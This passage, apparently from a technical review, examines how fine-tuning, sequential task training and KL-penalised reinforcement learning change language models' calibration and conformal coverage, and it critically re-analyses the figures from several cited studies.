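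Given Wang and colleagues' finding, replaying questions with a single correct answer that the model already knows could make it even more confident. The text in He and colleagues' trial is less risky because several words often fit the same gap, and distillation gives the model the earlier probabilities to match instead of one certain answer.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Later comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning have had conflicting results about which calibrates better. Steele fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on sentence pairs from SNLI, including some that 100 people had labelled. ECE was 0.018 with full fine-tuning, 0.152 with LoRA at rank 4, and 0.149 with LoRA at rank 16.

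These figures apparently describe the examples used for training. The fully fine-tuned model had an average confidence of 0.96 but got only 67% of the validation examples right. If its confidence was the same on those examples, its ECE there would be at least about 0.29. LoRA at rank 4 had an average confidence of 0.76 and a validation accuracy of 54%, which would give a gap of about 0.22. LoRA could well be better calibrated than full fine-tuning on new examples. Steele also ran the calibration analysis only once and used the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, for every method. That is a fifth to a tenth of the rates that He and colleagues chose for LoRA after a search, so Steele's LoRA models may not have trained enough.

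LoRA did better than full fine-tuning in Wang and colleagues' experiments. On ARC-Challenge, ECE was 16.5% after LoRA and 29.8% after full fine-tuning, but accuracy also differed, at 81.4% for LoRA and 66.8% for full fine-tuning. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was close to the sum of accuracy and ECE, or about 98% for LoRA and 97% for full fine-tuning. In that case, nearly all the difference in calibration comes from the difference in accuracy. Full fine-tuning may have damaged the model's knowledge while leaving its confidence unchanged, which would be ordinary forgetting. The two runs also used different learning rates and batch sizes, so those settings may have caused the damage.

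### A learning rate that depends on the loss

Developers can also limit forgetting by taking smaller training steps when an update is likely to do more damage. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proposes a method of this kind, called FINCH. It starts from a bound on how much a single step can raise the loss on old data:

rise in old loss ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of new examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. To derive it, the researchers first show that a step can change the log-probability of an old answer only in proportion to the learning rate and the size of the gradient. They then show that the gradient is at most proportional to √L. FINCH therefore sets the learning rate in proportion to 1/√L, up to a maximum. When the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles.

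The old loss in this bound is cross-entropy, which depends on confidence as well as accuracy. But the researchers measured forgetting as the change in average score on four general tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on facts about invented authors, on chemistry questions, or on instructions in Galician, a language with few speakers. To measure calibration, they asked the model to state its confidence on TruthfulQA and computed the Brier score, multiplied here by 100. Each cell lists the result on the new task, the change in the general test average, and the change in the Brier score, where an increase is worse.

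| Method | Invented authors | Chemistry | Galician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% / −9.6 / +14.7 | 62.5% / −10.9 / +1.4 | 89.0% / −14.3 / +6.2 |
| Equal weight penalty | 83.5% / −5.4 / +13.6 | 57.5% / −11.0 / +6.7 | 92.0% / −18.6 / +5.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3% / −7.4 / +14.9 | 51.7% / −2.1 / +5.2 | 90.5% / −13.4 / +12.7 |
| Ignoring high-loss tokens | 53.8% / +0.6 / +1.9 | 49.2% / +0.4 / +0.1 | 81.5% / −1.0 / +12.3 |
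| FINCH | 83.3% / +0.1 / +9.1 | 65.0% / −1.6 / +2.6 | 90.0% / −2.4 / +3.3 |

(For authors and chemistry, the new-task result is accuracy. For Galician, it is the rate at which another model judged the language at least as good as the starting model's, adjusted for ties.)

With the invented authors, FINCH learned the new facts as well as SFT did, with no average loss on the general tests. It reduced the rise in the Brier score from 14.7 to 9.1 points, so more than 60% of the rise remained after the measured forgetting had disappeared. On chemistry, SFT lost 10.9 points on the general tests and its Brier score rose by only 1.4 points, while FINCH lost 1.6 points and its Brier score rose by 2.6. In the Galician runs, ignoring high-loss tokens almost eliminated forgetting, yet the Brier score rose by 12.3 points. If one process caused both the forgetting and the rise in the Brier score, the two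 should be more closely correlated than they are here.

Even FINCH's advantage with the invented authors may not reflect better-calibrated confidence, because the Brier score also rises when accuracy falls. If a model states 90% confidence in every answer, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so each percentage point of lost accuracy adds 0.8 points on the table's scale. SFT lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 13.9 points, which would account for about 11 points of the 14.7-point rise in its Brier score. FINCH lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, which would account for only about 2 points of its 9.1-point rise. The calculation is rough, since stated confidence varies and the accuracy figures appear to come from a separate test, but it suggests that FINCH mainly preserved correct answers.

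The experiment is also limited as evidence about base models because the starting model was already an assistant and the researchers measured only stated confidence. The weight penalty's poor results may reflect a bad setting, since its strength was fixed, whereas He and colleagues tuned theirs for each task. The Galician comparison is also uncertain because SFT and another method have identical figures for calibration, truthfulness and the detection of false answers, so one row may be a copying error.

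Wang and colleagues' results suggest why FINCH protects accuracy better than calibration. FINCH takes small steps while the new material is unfamiliar and larger ones as the loss falls. In Wang and colleagues' runs on known questions, confidence kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, when the training loss would normally be low. FINCH, which is designed to prevent forgetting, may therefore take larger steps while the model is becoming overconfident.

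## Trials of weight constraints and replay over a sequence of tasks

Developers often fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so small losses of calibration could add up. Marek and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting with a KL penalty on replayed text, but they mostly trained on one new task and caution that a series of tasks could bring new problems. The main trial of such a series compares ten remedies, again with cross-entropy training. None of the tasks rewards a change in the model's confidence on earlier ones, so any such change is a side effect.

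### Experience replay

Experience replay keeps a small store of examples from earlier tasks. Each training batch for a new task mixes new examples with some from the store, and the loss is computed the same way for both.

Reservoir sampling is the usual way to keep the store representative without letting it grow. Once a store of m examples is full, the n-th example to arrive enters with probability m/n and replaces a randomly chosen one. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in the store.

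### Split conformal prediction

Shihab and colleagues measured reliability mainly by conformal coverage, which is how often the set of answers from a conformal method contains the right one. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure, here with a target of 90%:

1. Set aside some questions with known answers that the model does not train on, say 200.
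2. Give each possible answer a score that is high when the model finds it unlikely. Shihab and colleagues use −log p, where p is the model's probability for the answer.
3. Sort the scores of the 200 right answers and take the 181st smallest as the threshold (0.9 × 201, rounded up).
4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new question comes from the same source as the 200, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 181/201 chance, just over 90%, of being among the lowest 181. This is an average over questions, so a method can meet the target by covering nearly all easy questions and far fewer hard ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs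 that no method can guarantee coverage for each question without further assumptions.

The base model in the earlier example gets 90% of one group of two-choice questions right and 60% of a second group of equal size, with confidence to match. It gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.60 in 75% of cases and at least 0.40 in 95%, so the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.40. With that threshold, the model returns one answer to each question in the first group and both answers to each question in the second. Its sets contain 1.5 answers on average and include the right answer 95% of the time.

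The guarantee also requires that the model stay the same. After further fine-tuning, its probabilities change and the old threshold may no longer fit. Earlier research mostly dealt with changes in the data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) presents a method that widens the sets after recent misses and narrows them after a run of successes. *Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) notes that even subtle shifts in the data can sharply reduce coverage.

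### Eight sequences of tasks

Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned five models on eight sequences of tasks, using LoRA and 10,000 training examples per task. The sequences included the language tests in GLUE and SuperGLUE, moves from general questions to law or medicine, exam questions of increasing difficulty, news on changing topics, and a "Mixed" sequence that combined several of these. The eighth sequence, on programming, needed a substitute for coverage because its answers are open-ended, so the averages below are calculated from the results for the other seven. They are losses at the end of a sequence, in percentage points.

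| Model | Coverage lost | Accuracy lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 20.7 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 17.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3 1B | 17.6 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 24.6 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

Shihab and colleagues report that coverage loss was about 3.4 times accuracy loss, although the averages in their table imply about 3.7. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B on GLUE, coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while accuracy fell by only three points. The two largest models lost the least accuracy but the most coverage. Harmon and colleagues also found that larger models forget less during instruction tuning. A developer who checks only accuracy might therefore wrongly conclude that scale solves the problem.

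The detailed results for one run are less convincing. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B was right on 30% of questions in MNLI, a GLUE task with three labels, which is no better than guessing. Training on SST-2, an unrelated task about the sentiment of film reviews, cut MNLI coverage from 0.87 to 0.34. Accuracy changed by only two points, but it started at chance and so had little room to fall. If the model's probabilities contained no information about the right label, coverage would equal the average set size divided by three, and the sets would have shrunk from about 2.6 labels to one. Training changed the model's confidence, but the model had no knowledge of MNLI to forget.

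Coverage in this run also recovered, averaging 0.90 over the six GLUE tasks at the start, 0.67 after the first round of training and 0.93 after the last. But the summary table lists an average loss of 15 points over three runs for the same model at the end of the same sequence. Shihab and colleagues describe this run as representative and say that such averages typically vary by only one to three points, so the two sets of figures are hard to reconcile.

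### Ten remedies

If ordinary forgetting caused the loss of coverage, methods that prevent forgetting should reduce that loss. Shihab and colleagues tested ten such methods on Llama-3 8B with the Mixed sequence.

| Method | How it protects earlier tasks | Accuracy lost | Coverage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No protection | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | 4.1 | 28.5 |
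| Synaptic intelligence | The same, with importance tracked during training | 4.6 | 29.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | Matches the earlier model's outputs on new examples | 3.8 | 27.9 |
| Experience replay, 1% | Mixes in stored examples | 3.2 | 25.3 |
| Experience replay, 5% | Mixes in stored examples | 1.7 | 22.8 |
| A-GEM | Corrects updates that would raise the loss on stored examples | 2.9 | 24.6 |
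| O-LoRA | Uses separate directions in weight space for each task | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| PackNet | Reserves some of the weights for each task | 3.5 | 30.2 |
| DualPrompt | Learns prompts and selects them from a pool | 2.1 | 23.4 |
| CODA-Prompt | Learns prompts and blends them from a pool | 2.0 | 22.9 |

EWC halved the accuracy loss but reduced the coverage loss by only 14%. Replay with a 5% store prevented 80% of the accuracy loss and 31% of the coverage loss. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports a similar result for a single new task. FINCH prevented the measured forgetting but did not prevent most of the rise in the Brier score.

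Accuracy loss and coverage loss are still correlated across the ten remedies (about 0.89), and the methods that preserved accuracy best generally preserved coverage best too. A straight line fitted to the ten results gives a coverage loss of about 18 points at zero accuracy loss. Part of the coverage loss therefore seems to accompany ordinary forgetting, but more than half of the 33 points lost in plain fine-tuning would remain even if accuracy were fully preserved.

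These figures may underestimate some of the remedies. Shihab and colleagues report only one penalty strength for EWC, and a stronger penalty might protect more coverage but somewhat reduce performance on the new tasks. PackNet's result is odd because the original method freezes an earlier task's weights and uses only those for that task, so neither accuracy nor coverage should change. Shihab and colleagues gave each task a quarter of the weights, which is enough for only four tasks, and the Mixed sequence seems to have more.

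They argue that replay fails to preserve coverage because training on the old examples also disturbs the model's probabilities. Overfitting could be part of the reason. If 5% of an earlier task's 10,000 examples are stored and make up half of the training data, the model trains on each one about 60 times while learning the second task. Repeated training on so few examples, each with one certain answer, could make the model overconfident on other questions from the old task.

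### Scores that move while the answer stays

Shihab and colleagues propose that fine-tuning changes the whole distribution of scores more than it changes which answer comes first. Suppose fine-tuning sharpens the model in the example as before, to a confidence of 0.996 on one group and 0.73 on the other. Accuracy remains at 75%, but the less likely answer in the doubtful group now has a probability of 0.27, below the old threshold of 0.40. The model therefore returns only one answer to every question, and coverage falls from 95% to 75%.

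To test this explanation, they measured how much accuracy, coverage and the distribution of scores had changed after each round of training in the Pythia-1.4B run on GLUE. They measured the shift in the score distribution by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. This shift explained 89% of the variation in coverage change, while the change in accuracy explained 18%.

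This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. Coverage is the share of right answers whose scores fall below the threshold, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest change in that share at any threshold. Coverage therefore can't change by more than the distance, as one of the paper's lemmas proves, so a strong correlation is partly built into the definitions. Accuracy was also unlikely to explain much, since the model started at or near chance on several of the six tasks.

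A fall in coverage does not by itself show that a model has become overconfident. If a question has three possible answers and the threshold is a probability of 0.40, a model that gives each answer one third will return an empty set. Shihab and colleagues describe the models as becoming "confidently wrong", and the MNLI result fits that description, but coverage could also fall because the models became less confident.

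### Calibration replay

Their remedy, calibration replay, does not change the model's weights. For each task, it stores 200 labelled examples that the model never trains on. After every round of fine-tuning, it scores these examples with the current model and computes a new threshold for each task. The table compares it with other corrections for Llama-3 8B on the Mixed sequence.

| Correction | Coverage lost |
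|---|---|
| Old thresholds | 33.1 |
| One threshold, refitted on the latest task only | 12.8 |
| One temperature per task | 11.4 |
| One threshold, refitted on all tasks together | 5.6 |
| One threshold per task, refitted on 200 examples | 1.8 |
| One threshold per task, refitted on 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 |

A single threshold for all tasks guarantees 90% coverage only on average, so it could cover 99% of the right answers in one task and 81% in another. A separate threshold for each task avoids this, and the small loss that remains is close to what chance would produce. The true coverage of a threshold refitted on 200 examples varies by about two percentage points from one random sample to another.

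The method needs modest storage, although the paper's comparison with experience replay is misleading. It compares 1,600 stored examples for eight tasks with roughly 100,000 for ordinary replay with a 1% store. But for eight tasks with 10,000 training examples each, a 1% store would hold only 800.

The tables also contain conflicting accuracy figures. In one, Llama-3 8B with calibration replay lost 8 points of accuracy on the Mixed sequence, and in another it lost 1.9. The method changes only the thresholds, so accuracy must be the same as in plain fine-tuning, where the loss was 8.3 points. That makes 8 the plausible figure. The 1.9 would make sense if that run had combined calibration replay with a method that protects accuracy.

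### Restored coverage and lost knowledge

The proof by Shihab and colleagues does not establish, as they conclude, that the problem is outdated thresholds and not an irreparable loss of capability. It assumes only that the stored examples and the new questions come from the same source, and nothing about the quality of the model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the absence of any assumptions about the model as a basic feature of the method.

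A model whose probabilities are unrelated to the right answer can therefore still reach its target coverage. On questions with four options, a refitted threshold will give it 90% coverage by returning 3.6 options on average. *Online scalable Gaussian processes with conformal prediction for guaranteed coverage* (2024) describes the same effect in Gaussian processes, where the prediction sets grow as the model's fit to the data gets worse.

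The earlier comparison between sharpened and collapsed confidence makes the difficulty concrete. The collapsed model is 99% confident on both groups.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage, old threshold | Coverage, old threshold and best temperature | Coverage, refitted threshold | Average set size, refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 75% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.5 |
| Sharpened | 75% | 75% | 95% | 95% | 1.5 |
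| Collapsed | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 2 |

Both changed models lose the same coverage under the old threshold, and refitting the threshold restores it in both. Only the size of the prediction sets shows that the collapsed model now has to return both answers to every question. To support their conclusion, Shihab and colleagues would need to report set sizes, or a measure of ranking such as AUROC, before and after the sequence, but they report neither.

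Their result for temperature scaling is more informative. They must have used the old thresholds, because refitting them would have restored coverage almost completely. In the example, a temperature restores coverage under the old threshold only if the model has kept the difference between the groups. In the experiment, one temperature per task recovered about two thirds of the lost coverage, which suggests that much of the change was sharpening. However, when a question has several options, a higher temperature can also raise coverage by letting more wrong answers into the sets, so set sizes are needed to interpret this result.

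Ye and colleagues measured set sizes for nine open models or model families on five kinds of multiple-choice task. They set a new threshold for each model, so nearly all the models reached 90% coverage. The number of answers needed to reach it varied between models, and instruction tuning tended to increase it. Outdated thresholds can't explain the increase, so some released assistants may have lost real information about which answers are plausible. But a set can also grow because the model has become less accurate or less used to the prompt format.

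### Earlier work on image classifiers

Before these experiments on language models, researchers had studied calibration over sequences of tasks in small image classifiers. *Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (Li, Piccoli and colleagues, 2024) used handwritten digits (Split MNIST), photographs (Split CIFAR-100), satellite images (EuroSAT) and frames from Atari games. Each task introduced new classes or, for Atari, a new game. The table gives accuracy and then ECE, both in per cent, over all tasks at the end of the sequence.

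| Training | Digits | Photographs | Satellite images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at once | 93.0 / 4.5 | 64.4 / 14.6 | 91.5 / 4.5 | 55.1 / 2.2 |
| One after another | 19.9 / 70.3 | 7.9 / 72.4 | 19.8 / 76.6 | 20.6 / 34.6 |
| With experience replay | 91.0 / 3.8 | 40.4 / 38.4 | 80.6 / 11.1 | 29.3 / 48.9 |
| With DER++ | 92.7 / 2.0 | 35.2 / 36.5 | 77.4 / 11.3 | 32.4 / 12.5 |

On the digits, the sequentially trained classifier was right about 20% of the time, which is what it would score if it recognised only the two digits in the latest task, but its average confidence was around 90%. The calibration error came from ordinary forgetting, because accuracy collapsed while confidence stayed high. Replay restored both accuracy and calibration. In post-trained language models, by contrast, confidence usually rises while accuracy barely changes.

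DER++ stores the classifier's earlier logits along with each example and trains the classifier to reproduce them. On Atari, its accuracy was only three points higher than with ordinary replay, but its ECE was about a quarter as high. *NPCL* (Jha, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gives a cleaner comparison, between ordinary replay and DER, an earlier version of the same method. With a store of just five photographs from CIFAR-100, ordinary replay had an accuracy of 9.4% and an ECE of 0.80, while DER had an accuracy of 9.0% and an ECE of 0.46. Replaying earlier outputs seems to protect calibration in a way that replaying the correct labels does not. This agrees with He and colleagues' joint training, where distillation from the pretrained model further improved results on some tests. None of the ten methods that Shihab and colleagues tried replays old examples with the model's old outputs.

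Li and colleagues also tested an early version of calibration replay, which they call "replayed calibration." It keeps held-out examples from earlier tasks and fits a rescaling of the logits to them and to held-out examples from the latest task. It lowered ECE in 34 of 36 comparisons with rescaling on the latest task alone. For a model trained on satellite images with experience replay, one form of rescaling gave an ECE of 15.1% without the old calibration examples and 4.7% with them. Because the method fits one correction for all tasks, it can, like a pooled threshold, be right on average while leaving the model miscalibrated on each task.

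The fitted correction could also interfere with learning, because Li and colleagues left it in place while the classifier trained on the next task. On the photographs, temperature scaling with replayed calibration cut ECE from 38.4% to 14.6%, but accuracy fell from 40.4% to 15.3%. Shihab and colleagues' method avoids this problem by keeping the thresholds out of training.

Jha and colleagues mainly studied their own classifier, NPCL, which combines replay with separate components for each task and estimates its uncertainty from several random samples. On two sequences of 20 digit-recognition tasks, its uncertainty rose most on the tasks where it lost the most accuracy, as a calibrated model's should when it forgets. This shows that forgetting need not lead to overconfidence, but the result may owe much to NPCL's design, so it doesn't show that forgetting generally makes a network less confident.

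### From labelled tasks to rewards

The sequences of supervised tasks show that side effects of training alone can change a model's confidence considerably. The training loss on film reviews did not depend on Pythia-1.4B's probabilities for MNLI, but training on the reviews changed them anyway. The supervised stage of an assistant's post-training could well have similar effects on questions outside that stage's data.

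We can't tell from these trials how much of the overconfidence after RLHF or RLVR comes from the reward, because nothing in their training objective favours overconfidence on the old tasks. Most of the coverage loss remained under EWC and replay even without a reward working against them, so they seem unlikely to fully preserve calibration under one. However, coverage under an old threshold is a demanding measure, and Shihab and colleagues did not test whether the same methods preserve a base model's calibration on general questions.

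*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-task sequence with a different objective. In its form of on-policy distillation, the target probabilities come from a copy of the model that is also given a worked solution. These targets include the tokens that state the model's confidence. Because the copy has the solution, its targets favour near-certain confidence, and the model learns to state that confidence without having the solution. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on questions about using software tools. The ranking column is the chance that a right answer has strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

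| Trained on | Accuracy | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither task | 64.7% | 0.324 | 0.396 |
| Chemistry | 66.2% | 0.329 | 0.166 |
| Tool use | 67.6% | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| Chemistry, then tool use | 64.7% | 0.352 | 0.000 |

Accuracy stayed about the same while the ranking score fell to zero. The score exaggerates the change because it counts ties as failures, so a model whose stated confidence is always 100% scores zero, although its AUROC would be 0.5. The fall after training on chemistry alone is a side effect, since that training included no questions about tools. But in the same experiment with Olmo-3-7B, another open model, the score barely changed (from 0.351 to 0.360).

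Zhang and colleagues then replaced the stated confidence in the training targets with the share of the model's sampled answers that were right. After training on chemistry and then tool use, with no replay or weight constraint, the model had a ranking score of 0.510, an ECE of 0.253 and an accuracy of 66.2%. The improvement from a better target fits the explanation based on the training objective, although the starting model was already an overconfident assistant.

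They call the original failure "calibration forgetting", but in both orders they tested the model only on the task it had just learned, so their sequences don't show whether it forgot the earlier one. That would require measuring its confidence on tool use after it had learned chemistry.

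## Trials of KL penalties towards an earlier model

In reinforcement learning, the reward itself can favour overconfidence, so preserving calibration by anchoring the model to an earlier version is harder than in the supervised trials. The usual anchor is a KL penalty, which limits changes in the model's probabilities but does not directly limit changes in its weights.

### How the penalty works

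After the model has written an answer, the training code looks up the probability of each token under the current model and under a frozen earlier copy, often the SFT model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty as

penalty at a token ≈ β × (log of its current probability − log of its earlier probability)

The penalty applies at every token, while the reward usually comes only at the end of the answer. With β = 0.04, the penalty is 0.016 for a token whose probability has risen from 0.6 to 0.9, but 0.27 for one that has risen from 0.001 to 0.9, which is more than a quarter of a reward of 1.

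Averaged over the current model's answers, these penalties add up to the reverse KL divergence. Forward KL averages over the earlier model's answers instead:

reverse KL = average over current answers of log(current probability ÷ earlier probability)

forward KL = average over earlier answers of log(earlier probability ÷ current probability)

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters when training removes the model's uncertainty. In the earlier example of indistinguishable questions, the base model gives the leading answer a probability of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. Raising that probability to 1 gives a reverse KL of only 0.36, because reverse KL averages over the trained model's answers, which no longer include the other answer. The forward KL is infinite, because the base model gave the other answer 30% of the time and the trained model never does. The table shows the confidence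 that maximises reward minus penalty in each case.

| β | With a reverse KL penalty | With a forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.945 | 0.89 |
| 0.04 | above 0.999 | 0.97 |

Forward KL preserves uncertainty better when the penalty is weak, but neither penalty restores the earlier 0.70. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, under forward KL, if one strategy earns at least Δ more than every other, the others together keep at most β/Δ times their earlier share. In the example, β = 0.04 and Δ = 0.4, so the other strategies keep at most 0.04 ÷ 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.03, or 3%.

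It is not always clear from a published description which KL penalty a model was trained with. Shah and colleagues show that the usual GRPO code, which is meant to apply a reverse KL penalty, has the average gradient of a forward KL at each token. In their training runs on mathematics, increasing the penalty's weight, β, lowered the scores.

That drawback is the main reason many recent recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty. Under reverse KL, solutions that the earlier model almost never wrote tend to stay rare. *SAGE* (2026) says that the penalty provides stability but limits exploration, and *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that it caps performance.

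### Reasoning gains against calibration

In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how dropping the KL penalty affects calibration. They trained the base models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, using GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. They tested calibration on TruthfulQA, which the training did not include. The model answered each multiple-choice question ten times, and its confidence was the share of those answers that matched its most common one. The MATH score is the share of test problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

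| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.410 | 0.489 | 0.102 | 0.591 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.610 | 0.350 | 0.210 | 0.560 |
| GRPO, reverse KL | 0.510 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.605 |
| GRPO, skewed KL | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.132 | 0.597 |
| GSPO, no penalty | 0.701 | 0.304 | 0.260 | 0.564 |
| GSPO, reverse KL | 0.590 | 0.469 | 0.131 | 0.600 |
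| GSPO, skewed KL | 0.693 | 0.459 | 0.139 | 0.598 |

With GRPO, the reverse KL penalty prevented almost four fifths of the rise in ECE but also halved the gain on MATH. The pattern was the same with DAPO.

The last column suggests this is a different kind of miscalibration from the one in released assistants. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, so after GRPO without a penalty it was at most about 0.56. (The bound is approximate because the accuracy comes from single answers and the ECE from majority votes.) Unless the base model was underconfident, training did not raise its confidence on these questions. Its accuracy fell by 14 points while its confidence stayed about the same, which is enough to explain the whole rise in ECE.

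Li and colleagues explain the result differently. When the model was trained without a KL penalty, the entropy of its token probabilities fell almost to zero, which they argue made it overconfident. But a model that was nearly certain of every TruthfulQA answer and right 35% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.65. The measured ECE was lower, so the fall in entropy on mathematics evidently did not carry over fully to TruthfulQA.

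Ordinary forgetting would produce this loss of accuracy on unrelated questions with no change in confidence. Part of the drop may be due to format, though, because the evaluation takes the first token of the reply as the chosen option, and a model trained to reason about mathematics may start with a word instead of a letter.

### Training on only rewarded or only penalised answers

To separate the effect of reinforcing good answers from that of discouraging bad ones, Li and colleagues trained one copy of the 3B model only on answers that scored above their group's average and another only on those that scored below it.

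| Training | MATH, without / with reverse KL | TruthfulQA accuracy, without / with | ECE, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded answers only | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.379 / 0.47 | 0.190 / 0.142 |
| Penalised answers only | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.31 / 0.42 | 0.242 / 0.171 |
| Both | 0.61 / 0.51 | 0.35 / 0.48 | 0.210 / 0.125 |

They link the first copy's calibration error to overconfidence, because rewarding a correct final answer reinforces every step that led to it, including faulty ones. They link the second copy's error to a form of forgetting. Penalising a wrong answer lowers the probability of every token in it, but most of the steps a good base model writes are sound even when its final answer is wrong. Training therefore degrades grammar, coherence and factual knowledge, which they say leaves the model too uncertain.

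The figures are more consistent with damage than with uncertainty. If the second copy had been underconfident throughout, its average confidence would have been about 7% (0.31 − 0.242). But confidence here is the share of the most common of ten answers, which is at least 10% and normally much more, so the copy was probably overconfident on many questions too.

The two copies differ more clearly in how the penalty affected their MATH scores. In the copy trained on rewarded answers, reverse KL lowered ECE but also cut the gain on MATH from 9 points to 4, as we would expect if the penalty were working against the reward. In the copy trained on penalised answers, it improved both ECE and MATH. This fits the forgetting explanation, which predicts that the penalty will not reduce performance on the new task. However, this copy had lost ability on the task it was being trained on, so "forgetting"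 describes what happened only loosely.

### The skewed penalty

CARE-RFT replaces reverse KL with a "skew" version that compares the current model with a mixture of itself and the earlier model:

average over current answers of log(current ÷ (α × current + (1 − α) × earlier))

With α = 0, this is ordinary reverse KL. With α = 0.8, the value used in the main runs, the logarithm cannot exceed log(1/0.8), or 0.22, however improbable the token used to be. For the token that went from 0.001 to 0.9, the logarithm is 0.22 instead of 6.8. The pressure against lowering a token's probability still grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The penalty therefore does little to stop the model from adopting new steps, while still strongly discouraging it from abandoning old ones.

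In the 3B model, the skewed penalty kept 95% of GRPO's gain on MATH, with an ECE of 0.132 against 0.125 for reverse KL. In the 7B model, ECE was 0.089 before training, 0.145 after GRPO without a penalty and 0.086 after GRPO with the skewed penalty. The 7B model scored 0.699 on MATH with the skewed penalty and 0.724 without a penalty. The value of α mattered little. At 0.4 the 3B model scored 0.562 on MATH with an ECE of 0.128, and at 0.9 it scored 0.592 with an ECE of 0.138.

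This is good evidence that most of the calibration error on TruthfulQA was a side effect and was not necessary for better reasoning. It does not show that the skewed penalty limits overconfidence when overconfidence increases the reward. In the example of indistinguishable questions, the optimum under the skewed penalty is 0.96 at β = 1 and 0.996 at β = 0.2, so this penalty allows more overconfidence than reverse KL does. A test of calibration on questions like those in the training data could well give a different result.

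It is also unclear why the penalty should help on TruthfulQA, since the training code computes it on mathematics problems. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) points out that a penalty computed on the fine-tuning data does not constrain the model on other prompts. Any protection on those prompts has to come through the shared weights, which presumably move less when the model's answers to mathematics problems change less.

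### Anchoring to an early checkpoint

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) anchor the KL penalty to an early checkpoint of the same training run instead of the pretrained model. They noticed that ECE often reaches its minimum early and then rises, while accuracy improves only slightly. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on SciQ, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 93.0% at an early step to 93.4% later, while ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%.

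Their method freezes the early model and adds a forward KL penalty to keep the current model's answer probabilities close to the early model's. A second term averages the early model's internal representations for each answer option and turns a question's similarity to these averages into another set of target probabilities. The table gives ECE and then accuracy, in per cent, on the exam used for training.

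| Llama-3-8B | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2 / 81.3 | 6.5 / 92.8 | 6.4 / 93.4 |
| Early anchor, KL penalty only | 7.5 / 81.1 | 2.7 / 91.3 | 4.2 / 93.3 |
| Early anchor, both terms | 3.6 / 80.9 | 1.7 / 92.7 | 2.2 / 93.9 |
| Late anchor, both terms | 9.7 / 80.1 | 6.6 / 92.9 | 5.1 / 94.3 |

The late anchor was a checkpoint with higher accuracy and worse calibration. It helped much less, and it did not help at all on ARC-Easy, so the benefit of a penalty that keeps the model near an earlier state is limited by how well calibrated that state was.

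The KL penalty conflicts little with cross-entropy here because, when the early model is calibrated, both push the model towards the same average probabilities. Adding α times the forward KL to cross-entropy is equivalent to training on a blend of the correct label and the early model's probabilities. With α = 0.3 and an early probability of 0.70 for the right answer, the target becomes (1 + 0.3 × 0.70) ÷ 1.3, or 0.93, so the model no longer trains towards certainty. Over many questions on which the early model is right 70% of the time, the average target for its leading answer is exactly 0.70. With a reward in place of cross-entropy, the same kind of penalty left the probability of the leading answer at 0.89 for β = 0.2.

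Whether these results concern forgetting depends on where the early calibration came from. Xie and colleagues also trained image classifiers from scratch. On one standard set of photographs, ECE was lowest around the 60th of 200 passes through the data and rose afterwards. These networks had no earlier task, and neither the data nor the objective changed during the run. Their loss of calibration is overfitting, because forgetting requires training on something else.

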